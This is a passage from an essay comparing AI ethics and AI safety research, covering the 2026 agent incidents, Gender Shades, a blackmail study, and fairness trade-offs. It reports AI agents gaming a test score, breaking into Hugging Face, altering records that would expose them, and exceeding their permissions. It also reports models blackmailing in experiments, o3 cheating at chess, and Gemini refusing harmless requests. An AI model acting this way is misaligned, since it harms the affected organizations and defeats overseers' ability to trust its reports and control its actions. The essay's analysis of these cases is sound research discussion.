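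The argument also depends on AI replacing people in nearly all kinds of work. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect that for decades, so they have little reason to accept the argument. Its claim about governments is also uncertain. Many states that depend on oil revenue are autocracies, as the argument would predict, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its workers, so it does not show what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed them.

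Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes an objection that applies both to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues: in their scenarios, all feedback makes matters worse and nobody organizes to prevent disaster, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies.

The protests against data centers and the school bans of 2026 support Jedlička's objection. Kulveit and colleagues expect such resistance to weaken as companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. People are resisting now, but it is too early to say whether they will succeed. Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke serious social conflict before anyone builds it. His objection is a reason to doubt that the gradual scenarios will unfold as written, but not a reason to expect a much safer future.

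### The same institutions and incentives

The owners of software may resist correction even when the software itself cannot. The Dutch tax authorities, for example, kept demanding money from innocent families for years. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe (2024) compare real failures with three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. They argue that engineers overlook the role of such resistance in accidents.

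They chose two fatal car crashes as examples for safe exploration. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. The operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over but relied too much on the system, and the car did not check well that he was paying attention. Both companies had a safety mechanism that failed because of how people used it.

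Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is Netflix, which released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. Customers sued over their privacy, and Netflix canceled a planned second contest. Nobody wanted the broken vase in Amodei and colleagues' example, but Netflix gained from the practice that put its customers at risk. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have canceled the contest without a law protecting video records. They note that companies have changed little in response to screen addiction, which carries less legal risk.

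Problems with oversight can also come from choosing the wrong task for AI. A Texas cancer center spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on treatment. Privacy laws kept Watson from learning from patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journals. It also failed to adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer. By the time the project ended, no doctor had trusted it enough to use it on patients.

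Raji and Dobbe want engineers to learn from cases like these, and want the people a system affects to help decide what counts as safe. The cases show that a technical description of an accident can miss the decision that would have prevented it. But Raji and Dobbe chose them to illustrate their argument, so they cannot show how often institutions are to blame.

It is less certain that a catastrophe would have the same causes as a car crash. A company that ignores warnings about a test car may well ignore warnings about a dangerous model, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about inadequate governance. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* goes further and objects to private companies having such power over the future at all. But a well-run company with good intentions could still lose control of a system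 if nobody knows how to align it.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed between July and October 2026 are a good test of all three claims because they were both present harms and failures of control. Real organizations suffered break-ins, and AI agents went beyond the limits people had set.

OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which some tasks may have been impossible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among the hardest 22%. The agents soon found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks as intended. They then spent most of their effort getting the scoring system to accept those answers, which included altering the records of what they had done. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly part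 of this effort. It peaked between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. The company found evidence of its agents' role on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, and it later found a fourth from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe.

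In August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, from a test in which it had deliberately given Claude internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that Claude's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases, some involving US government websites. The company said these had minimal impact.

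The break-in at Hugging Face fits well with the claim that present harms and catastrophe come from the same fault. The test score was a proxy for skill, much as cost was a proxy for medical need in the health-care program. But OpenAI's agents also altered the records that would have exposed them, which the health-care program could never have done.

The break-ins give less support to accumulation. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they made society as a whole more fragile, and they led to the sort of pushback that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual scenarios. OpenAI tightened its monitoring. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and California sued.

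The lawsuits against OpenAI also bear on the role of institutions, because they accuse one company of both present harms and a failure of control. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that before California sued over the break-in, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children and gives adults dangerous medical advice. No court has ruled on these claims.

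California's attorney general called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab faces. If so, the labs may all be taking the same shortcuts, or the problem may be hard to solve. The British institute's incident suggests that commercial pressure is not the whole explanation, because the institute is a public body and open internet access was still standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time.

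### Which remedies would have helped

Each community can explain part of what went wrong. Gebru blamed OpenAI for not isolating its models, and Raji and Dobbe's crash cases point to another management failure, since OpenAI admitted that it could have responded faster to some early signals. Safety researchers would also ask why the agents were willing to break in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the July and August incidents both to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

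Some remedies suit both communities. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This resembles the crash inquiries that Raji and Dobbe rely on. METR would mainly look at how training and deployment led to the agents' behavior, while Raji and Dobbe would also look at managers and the people affected.

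The table compares four remedies. The entries are judgments about how much each would help.

| Remedy | Biased health-care score | 2026 agent incidents | System that can defeat its monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking results against separate records | Revealed the bias | Helps if agents cannot alter the records | Unreliable |
| Isolation and monitoring | Little use | Could have prevented or shortened several break-ins | May fail |
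| Making companies liable | A reason to check before selling | A reason to isolate and monitor | Useful only beforehand |
| Training systems to respect limits | Little use | Would have helped, especially where agents had internet access | Essential, but nobody can yet do it reliably |

Isolation could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would not suit an agent meant to work online. Such an agent has to stay within limits even when it could get around them, so alignment research matters for today's products too. Alignment research would have done little for the patients whom the health-care program passed over, because that program did what its designers built it to do.

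Preventing some catastrophes, such as one caused by a system that can defeat its monitors, takes more than fixing present harms. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons, including emergency plans and international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of regulators who watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Those regulators could also deal with biased hiring software, but they would probably be too slow to stop a superintelligent system.

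Deliberate misuse is another example. A model that treats all its users fairly and gives accurate answers could still help someone make a biological weapon, and its accuracy would make it more dangerous. An audit for bias would not detect this risk. Preventing such misuse takes other measures, such as restricting what the model will help with and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every product passed its audit and nobody broke the law. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work to address it would have to happen after deployment, by managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure how much influence people are losing and to protect what remains. Income support would meet the basic needs of workers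 replaced by AI without restoring their power to strike.

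## What counts as evidence in each community

To be convinced that there is a problem, people in AI ethics usually want to see that a system has already treated someone badly. People in AI safety often argue about systems that nobody has built yet, so they have to rely on less direct evidence.

### An audit of face analysis

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of test photos couldn't show whether the software worked equally well for everyone, because about 80% of the people in one common collection and 86% in another had lighter skin.

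"Gender Shades" tested commercial gender-classification software on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and average skin color differs greatly between the African and the Nordic ones. The portraits were posed and evenly lit, which made the task easy for the software.

Buolamwini and Gebru grouped the faces by skin type rather than race, because racial categories differ between countries and people in the same category can look very different. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six types that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and the researchers called the first three "lighter" and the others "darker". The table gives the percentage of faces that each company's software got wrong in 2017, and the result for darker-skinned women when researchers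 repeated the test in August 2018.

| Company | Everyone | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

IBM's software identified people's gender correctly 88% of the time overall, but it labeled about 94 of 271 darker-skinned women as men and only one of 385 lighter-skinned men as a woman.

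Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had good photos of both lighter- and darker-skinned members. They ran this check because the European portraits tended to be sharper, which might have explained the gap. All of Microsoft's errors in the South African photos involved darker-skinned women, but the check included only 91 lighter-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru did not claim that skin color alone caused the errors, because the training photos may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender.

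The paper contains a labeling mistake that readers can find with a calculator. It says the error rates are based on "positive predictive value", which here would mean the share of faces labeled female that really belonged to women. IBM's software labeled about 177 darker-skinned women and 38 darker-skinned men as female, so that value is

177 ÷ (177 + 38) = 82%

The paper lists 82% as the "true positive rate" instead, so the two names are evidently swapped. The main finding still holds, because the software did get 34.7% of darker-skinned women wrong.

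The companies received the results in December 2017, two months before publication, and all three soon released new versions. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. The August 2018 test added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31% and 23%. This suggests that naming companies in public makes them act, but without 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, we can't tell how much they had improved.

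IBM later stopped making facial recognition software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender classification, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The Gender Shades audit was only one of the reasons, as companies also came under pressure to stop selling facial recognition to police after the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

### A test for blackmail

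Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is a typical AI safety study. It models the threat of an AI agent turning against the company it works for, like a disloyal employee. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), researchers had a model play the assistant of a fictional company and gave it a goal. The model then read emails revealing that an employee who might get in its way was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail.

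Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested were willing to do something harmful in at least some of its scenarios, according to the text reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have killed someone. Anthropic knew of no such case outside experiments. The argument from these results to future systems has four steps:

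1. Models from competing companies misbehave in the same kind of invented situation.
2. One company's training methods are therefore unlikely to be the cause.
3. The cause is probably something the models have in common, so later models may have it too.
4. Companies will give later models more access and less supervision, so the same behavior could do real damage.

The third step is uncertain because the common cause might be easy to remove. For example, all these models learned from human writing, which is full of schemes and threats, and better training might stop them from copying such behavior. The fourth step is a forecast about companies, which an experiment on models can't test.

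The agent incidents of 2026 made the general worry more credible, but breaking into Hugging Face to get a better test score is quite different from blackmailing a colleague.

### Testimony, thought experiments and proofs

AI ethics researchers also rely on documented cases and on what affected people tell them. The Algorithmic Justice League gave an award to Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested in front of his family after a facial recognition system misidentified him. His account shows the harm a mistake can do, which an error rate doesn't measure. Historical analysis can explain where a bias came from. Crawford and Calo, for example, wanted researchers to examine the history of Chicago's police data.

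In *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), one researcher defends small interview studies by saying "you can still learn a lot from 10 people". Ten interviews can uncover a harm that nobody had thought to measure and explain how it happens, but they can't establish how common it is. Another researcher, who does technical work, suspects that such evidence is easier to manipulate than numbers.

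AI safety researchers use thought experiments to examine situations that do not exist yet. For example, in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and 2024, Daniel Filan asked whether Google could automate itself if it could hire unlimited graduates. He thought Google would quickly run out of people to supervise them, so even a language model as capable as a person might not transform a company. The example reveals the hidden assumption that ability is all a company lacks, but it doesn't show how much supervision AI needs.

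Proofs are more rigorous but depend on their assumptions. One mathematical argument for expecting AI to seek power is that power helps an agent on average across all possible goals. But developers don't pick goals at random, so the result may not apply to the systems they build.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure what current models can do. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that leading models have surpassed experts with PhDs at helping to develop laboratory procedures in virology. This is good evidence about what the models know, but to find out whether a beginner could use that help to make a virus, researchers would have to study people as well as models.

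Most researchers see some value in studies of people. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI ethics and AI safety and asked how useful various methods would be for investigating four risks, including human extinction. For severe risks that already exist, researchers who study AI's social setting rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than other methods, and technical researchers rated them 0.42 points higher. For severe future risks, the technical researchers' preference fell to about 0.09 points, which may be because researchers can't interview people harmed by a system that doesn't exist yet. The survey may overstate agreement, since most participants came from a conference meant to bring the two fields together.

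Cost also affects which evidence researchers collect. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI.

### Forums, fellowships and preprints

Papers at FAccT and AIES go through peer review, but AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it. To collect a comparable set of safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to search the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

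In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how the AI safety community produces and spreads knowledge through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities reinforce each other. In their example, the community shapes an imaginary computer science student's beliefs, choice of job and reading. The student joins a reading group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discovers the forums, then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on those forums.

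*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Ahmed et al., 2026) found that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture, in which everyone starts from the same ideas. Its training programs could increase or reduce this risk, depending on whom they admit. The best known, MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, and its applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

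Safety researchers avoid traditional publishing mainly because it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years has a good reason not to wait. But other computer scientists complain that newcomers to safety research often rediscover existing methods, which outside reviewers might have pointed out. Transformer's criticism is more credible because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the work Transformer describes.

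Peer review does not guarantee accuracy, since *Gender Shades* passed it with two names swapped. A forum post can attract corrections within hours, though mostly from people who share the author's assumptions.

Researchers have done little comparable fieldwork on AI ethics. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left that community out, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that sociologists and anthropologists still need to study the divide. AI ethics may well have its own influential friendships and unquestioned ideas, but we know more about AI safety's insularity, partly because more people have looked for it.

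### Whether safety tests measure what they claim

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare tests like the blackmail study with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to talk in signs. When he reviewed the recordings, he found that trainers had unknowingly been prompting Nim. One of Nim's longest "sentences" was 16 signs that amounted to asking for an orange over and over.

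Summerfield and colleagues think AI safety researchers may be misleading themselves in a similar way. Anthropic's researchers had ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, so it may simply have followed the story to the ending they had prepared. Summerfield and colleagues raise a similar objection to tests in which models avoid being shut down, because researchers often tell the model both to finish a task at all costs and to stop. They suggest checking whether models waver just as much over harmless contradictions, such as being told to recommend one dessert and also that another is better.

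They also criticize a test in which models played chess against a much stronger program. They accept that OpenAI's o3 cheated when it tried to rewrite the positions on the board, which it did in 74% of games. But the researchers who ran the test also counted some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, though the model may just have played badly.

Some safety researchers reply that they offer an "existence proof". A single case is enough to prove that a model can behave in a certain way, even if it doesn't show how often the model will. This is a good defense of a modest claim, but Anthropic went further when it called the results a sign of "a more fundamental risk".

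Another possible reply is that tests should be extreme, as car crash tests are. Engineers know a lot about how a crash in a laboratory relates to one on the road, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says it is still difficult to link AI test results to real-world behavior and harm.

The evidence is stronger because similar problems appear in different tests, and one badly written scenario can't explain them all. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that in simulated operating systems, databases and other settings, some models exceeded their permissions or ignored instructions to stop.

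Tests can also miss dangers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a harmful ability, and cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that outside testers often have little time and limited access to the models. By contrast, Buolamwini and Gebru needed only the access any customer had.

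### Whether audits are too narrow

Safety researchers can object that an audit covers only existing systems, and usually only one of the tasks those systems perform. *Gender Shades* tested how well software guesses gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a suspect. A company can improve its software on the task that auditors tested without improving it on the others.

Audits are also bad at finding rare failures. If software fails once in 100,000 uses, the chance of finding a failure in 1,270 independent tests is only about 1.3%. Missing such failures is acceptable if each one harms one person and somebody can put it right, but not if a single failure could be catastrophic.

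AI ethics researchers can answer that past evidence helps predict the future. Developers build face-analysis services into new products, which inherit the services' errors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition programs in 2019 and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the program. *Gender Shades* had given people good reason to look for such disparities, though nobody could have calculated those figures from it. Narrow tests also produce numbers that a company has to explain.

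### Sociotechnical safety

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson propose a way to combine the two traditions. They argue that technical research alone can't limit the dangers of advanced AI, and that safety research has to be sociotechnical. Researchers therefore also need evidence about who uses and supervises a system and what happens when it fails.

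A sociotechnical version of the blackmail study could keep the laboratory test and add research in real companies. Researchers could study which emails companies let agents read, observe how employees supervise the agents, and ask whether someone who received a threat would know where to report it. They could then estimate how often the test's conditions occur in practice, which would provide some of the missing evidence connecting the test to real use.

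Research on explaining AI decisions is a good argument for testing models with users. Computer scientists developed methods for explaining a model's answers, assuming this would help people make better decisions. According to Bo and colleagues, experiments with users found that explanations can instead make people rely on a model too much and make worse decisions. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this.

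Sociotechnical research has less to offer on systems much more capable than today's, because nobody can observe a workplace that uses them. Bo and colleagues also warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to a study just to make it look more valid. A careful study of people may also take so long that the developer replaces the model before the results appear.

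## What safety researchers say against AI ethics

Most of the criticism in this dispute comes from AI ethics researchers and is aimed at AI safety. When Häggström planned his 2024 essay, he expected to find researchers in each field accusing those in the other of stealing attention. He found few safety researchers who wanted ethics researchers to step aside, apart from an occasional snide remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky and comparisons like Geoffrey Hinton's. The safety researchers he talks to almost never object to AI ethics work itself, but they get annoyed when ethics researchers tell them to stop talking about extinction.

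We can judge whether these criticisms are right, but not how many safety researchers would endorse them. Häggström's evidence comes from conversations rather than a survey, and he works mostly on the safety side. The criticism appears mainly in forums, newsletters and social media posts, which overrepresent people with a grievance. Published papers don't help much, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about 95% of them do not engage with the other field. Bristow and colleagues collected complaints from both sides but warn that they are describing stereotypes.

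### Ignoring the scale of the possible harm

In a 2023 Rolling Stone interview that Häggström quotes, Hinton considered the replacement of humans by much smarter machines the greater danger, but said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". A harsher version of this comparison likens work on biased algorithms to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

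A forum post, *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, lists other common versions of this criticism, such as the claim that laws already cover present harms but few deal with extinction. It then defends AI ethics, arguing that "existential" describes the size of a harm, not its kind, and that people should tackle problems like discrimination while they still can. Readers heavily downvoted the post, and one asked whether it was satire. But the most detailed reply criticized the writing, so the votes are weak evidence of what readers thought about AI ethics.

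Hardly anyone in AI ethics denies that extinction would be worse than a biased hiring tool. Émile Torres, who has written with Timnit Gebru against the ideas behind AI safety, also wrote a history of thinking about human extinction, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. The two sides disagree about how likely extinction is, and the Titanic comparison will convince only people who already think it is likely.

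Häggström complains, with more reason, that ethics researchers who dismiss existential risk rarely explain where the arguments for it go wrong. In a 2023 debate, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the risk "just science fiction". Häggström replies that a moon landing would have sounded like science fiction in 1920. But plenty of science fiction has never come true, so the comparison doesn't show whether the risk is real.

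His complaint is weaker now than in 2024. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since explained at length why they expect people to stay in control, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the unstated assumptions behind arguments for existential risk in *AI going rogue?*. But people who call the risk negligible should still give a rough probability, because a chance of 1 in 100 justifies very different spending from a chance of 1 in 30 million.

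### Underrating AI progress

Safety researchers also object to phrases like "spicy autocorrect". They say that people who use them never seriously consider what an agent built on a language model could do. Now that AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the phrase is hard to defend as a description of ability. Yet in August 2026, *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) still referred to "synthetic text extruding machines".

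*Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper on a related mistake. Piper says that Zitron, a technology commentator, doubts that AI has any uses, that AI companies' revenue figures are real and that the companies will build their planned data centers, among much else. With so many doubts, the plausible ones are hard to tell from the rest. Zitron is not part of AI ethics, but the warning applies to anyone in the field who disputes every claim the industry makes.

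Emily Bender would ask what exactly has progressed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate text and supposedly recognize criminals by their faces. A program's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no reason to trust a different program to identify criminals. This argument works well against sales claims but is weaker against safety researchers' concerns, because a single general-purpose model can now write proofs, find security flaws and advise patients.

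The artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio gives a better reply in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026). He accepts that agents have brought real improvements, partly because they can check one another's work. He argues that admitting this makes criticism more precise and does not mean accepting the hype. If software does a job well, for example, its critics can stop listing its errors and ask who profits from it and who had a say.

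### Demands too vague to build or enforce

One criticism is that AI ethics principles are too vague to guide engineers, who cannot do much with an instruction to "be fair". The best-known version of this criticism comes from outside AI safety. Companies and governments have published many sets of principles, and one website had collected more than 80. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls these principles meaningless, isolated and toothless.

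AI ethics principles are meaningless because almost anyone can claim to follow them. The oil and gas industry, for instance, promotes its use of AI as "sustainable". The principles are isolated because they barely affect engineers' daily work. In one experiment, researchers told software developers to consider their profession's code of ethics, and it made no discernible difference to their decisions. In another study, interviewees at five companies all said that ethics was important but that their AI development did not take it into account. The principles are also toothless because nobody enforces them. Google announced a council in 2019 to review its AI projects but gave it no power to stop any.

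Munn concludes that the principles are a "dangerous distraction" that takes money and expertise away from better work. This applies the distraction argument to AI ethics itself. Like Crawford and Calo, who made that argument about fears of superintelligence, Munn does not measure the diversion.

Despite its title, Munn's paper criticizes only part of the field. The alternatives he recommends include work by Gebru and her colleagues, such as the Gender Shades audit and "datasheets", which record where a data set came from and what it should be used for. These are specific enough for a company to carry out and for a law to require.

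Some criticism of vagueness comes from inside AI ethics. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that protests against "AI" as a single thing have no clear target and end up reinforcing the companies' hype. Bender and Muldowney's position is at least clear, since they reject even "responsible" use of AI products as an untenable middle ground. But it would be very hard to enforce, because more than a billion people use AI.

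### Exact definitions that conflict

Replacing vague words with exact definitions creates a different problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They set three conditions for treating two groups fairly:

- Calibration: in each group, 25% of the people with a score of 25% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
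- Balance for reoffenders: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for everyone else: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Suppose each group has 12 defendants, and the software gives everyone a score of either 25% or 75%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 25% | 4, of whom 1 reoffends | 8, of whom 2 reoffend |
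| People with a score of 75% | 8, of whom 6 reoffend | 4, of whom 3 reoffend |
| All reoffenders | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Reoffenders' average score | 68% | 55% |
| Everyone else's average score | 45% | 32% |

The scores are calibrated, but they fail both balance conditions. Of the people who do not reoffend, two out of five in group A get the high score, compared with one out of seven in group B.

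A cleverer choice of scores cannot fix this. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of reoffenders, counting 100% as one person. If reoffenders score less than 100%, the missing points must therefore go to people who do not reoffend:

everyone else's average = reoffenders' average shortfall × (reoffenders ÷ everyone else)

Suppose reoffenders have an average score of 65% in both groups, which is 35 points short of 100%. The missing points must go to the people who don't reoffend, so that each group's average score still equals its share of reoffenders. In group A, 7 × 35 = 245 points go to five non-reoffenders, who average 49%. In group B, 5 × 35 = 175 points go to seven non-reoffenders, who average 25%. The non-reoffenders' averages can match only if prediction is perfect, which leaves no missing points, or if both groups have the same share of reoffenders,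 known as the base rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can approximately meet all three fairness conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates. The result also applies to scores that people assign.

This explains a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in the United States. Critics found that it was more likely to overstate the risk of Black defendants and understate that of white defendants. Defenders replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both were right, because the critics meant balance and the defenders meant calibration. "Reoffending" here means a new arrest, so heavier policing of one group can itself raise that group's base rate.

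A safety researcher could conclude that nobody can follow an instruction to "remove the bias." The reply is that officials, like lenders, must choose between definitions of fairness and should do so openly. A court deciding whom to jail might give priority to protecting people who would not reoffend, while a program offering voluntary help might prefer calibrated scores. Legislators can require an agency to name and justify the definition it chose and to publish the error rates for each group.

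Alignment has a similar problem. Bristow and colleagues point out that an AI system could be aligned with people's goals, interests or expressed preferences, which can differ. Combining different people's preferences into one collective interest is also mathematically difficult.

### Google's Gemini pictures

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Gemini had produced Black Nazi soldiers and female "founding fathers", and users found it hard to get pictures of white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024). In a Free Press report relayed by Mind Matters (2024), some former employees said they were not surprised because, in their view, Google's culture put ideology ahead of excellence.

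Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave Google's more technical explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may well want variety, but the tuning did not allow for requests where a range makes no sense. He added that Gemini also became far too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

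Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired from its Ethical AI team in 2021, argued in Time that the company had misapplied her field's advice. She said developers should work out in advance how people will use a system, and that requests for historical pictures were easy to foresee. She accepted the measure's purpose, because she thought the developers had been right to worry that the software would show too many white people. She guessed that the employees best at anticipating uses had too little influence.

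People can always say that a failed measure was a good idea badly applied, but the claim is more credible when the advice existed beforehand. In this case, Mitchell, Gebru and others had already proposed "model cards" in 2019. These short documents report how a model performs under different conditions and for different groups. The case therefore fits better with half-followed advice than with bad advice.

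The critics still have a point, because public campaigns against one visible kind of error can push a company toward a crude fix, even if the researchers behind those campaigns recommend something better. Mitchell suggests that Google dealt with racial bias because it could easily foresee a scandal over it, while mistakes about context were less obvious.

AI safety researchers would also recognize the problem, because Google gave a model an objective and got results the company did not intend. The blogger Scott Alexander had already argued in 2022 that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by AI should work together, because the leading companies could not control their systems.

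### Attacking motives and associations

Häggström's harshest criticism is of a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres. The paper traces the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of movements that Torres named TESCREAL, an acronym whose last letters stand for effective altruism and longtermism, and links those movements to eugenics. Häggström calls this "grievance archaeology". An idea's origins do not show whether people can control a superintelligent machine. He also says that Gebru and Torres quoted Hinton's comparison without its last 14 words, in which Hinton called bias and discrimination urgent. The omission makes Hinton seem much more dismissive than he was.

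Motives and associations do matter when the public has to take a claim on trust. Outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model, so it is reasonable to ask what a company gains by calling it dangerously powerful. Motives and associations also help predict what people will do. Torres suspects that safety researchers who now want to slow down will join the race to superintelligence once they think they have solved alignment. A movement's past aims are some evidence of what its members will do, but they don't refute an argument about how AI systems behave.

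Safety researchers speculate about motives too. Häggström suggests that many ethics researchers see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups, and so struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. He admits this is speculative, but he also makes a claim about motive when he calls the shortened Hinton quotation "malicious".

### Taking one side in politics

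Bristow and colleagues report that some people on the safety side dismiss ethics researchers' concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues". Safety researchers have reason to worry when critics present AI as part of a fight between left and right, because extinction would kill people of all parties and laws to prevent it would have to survive changes of government. Duran introduced his November interview with Gebru by celebrating the midterm elections as a crushing blow to Silicon Valley and part of a fight to save democracy. The words were Duran's, but a conservative who worries about AI might have stopped listening at that point.

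Some critics in AI ethics are just as willing to attack the left. In their May episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat. Sanders is one of the best-known left-wing politicians in the United States, so they can't simply be following their political allies. But their guest had recently written an article placing technology policy on the front line between fascism and democracy, so the episode also shows why safety researchers worry.

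AI ethics cannot avoid politics entirely. Researchers can report the error rate of a piece of software without taking sides, but deciding whether the police should use it means taking a side. Safety researchers face the same difficulty when they ask governments to block dangerous training runs. Both fields can still appeal to more than one political party. The Dutch benefits scandal, for example, should trouble people who distrust powerful governments as much as people who oppose racism.

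## Political commitments and theories of power

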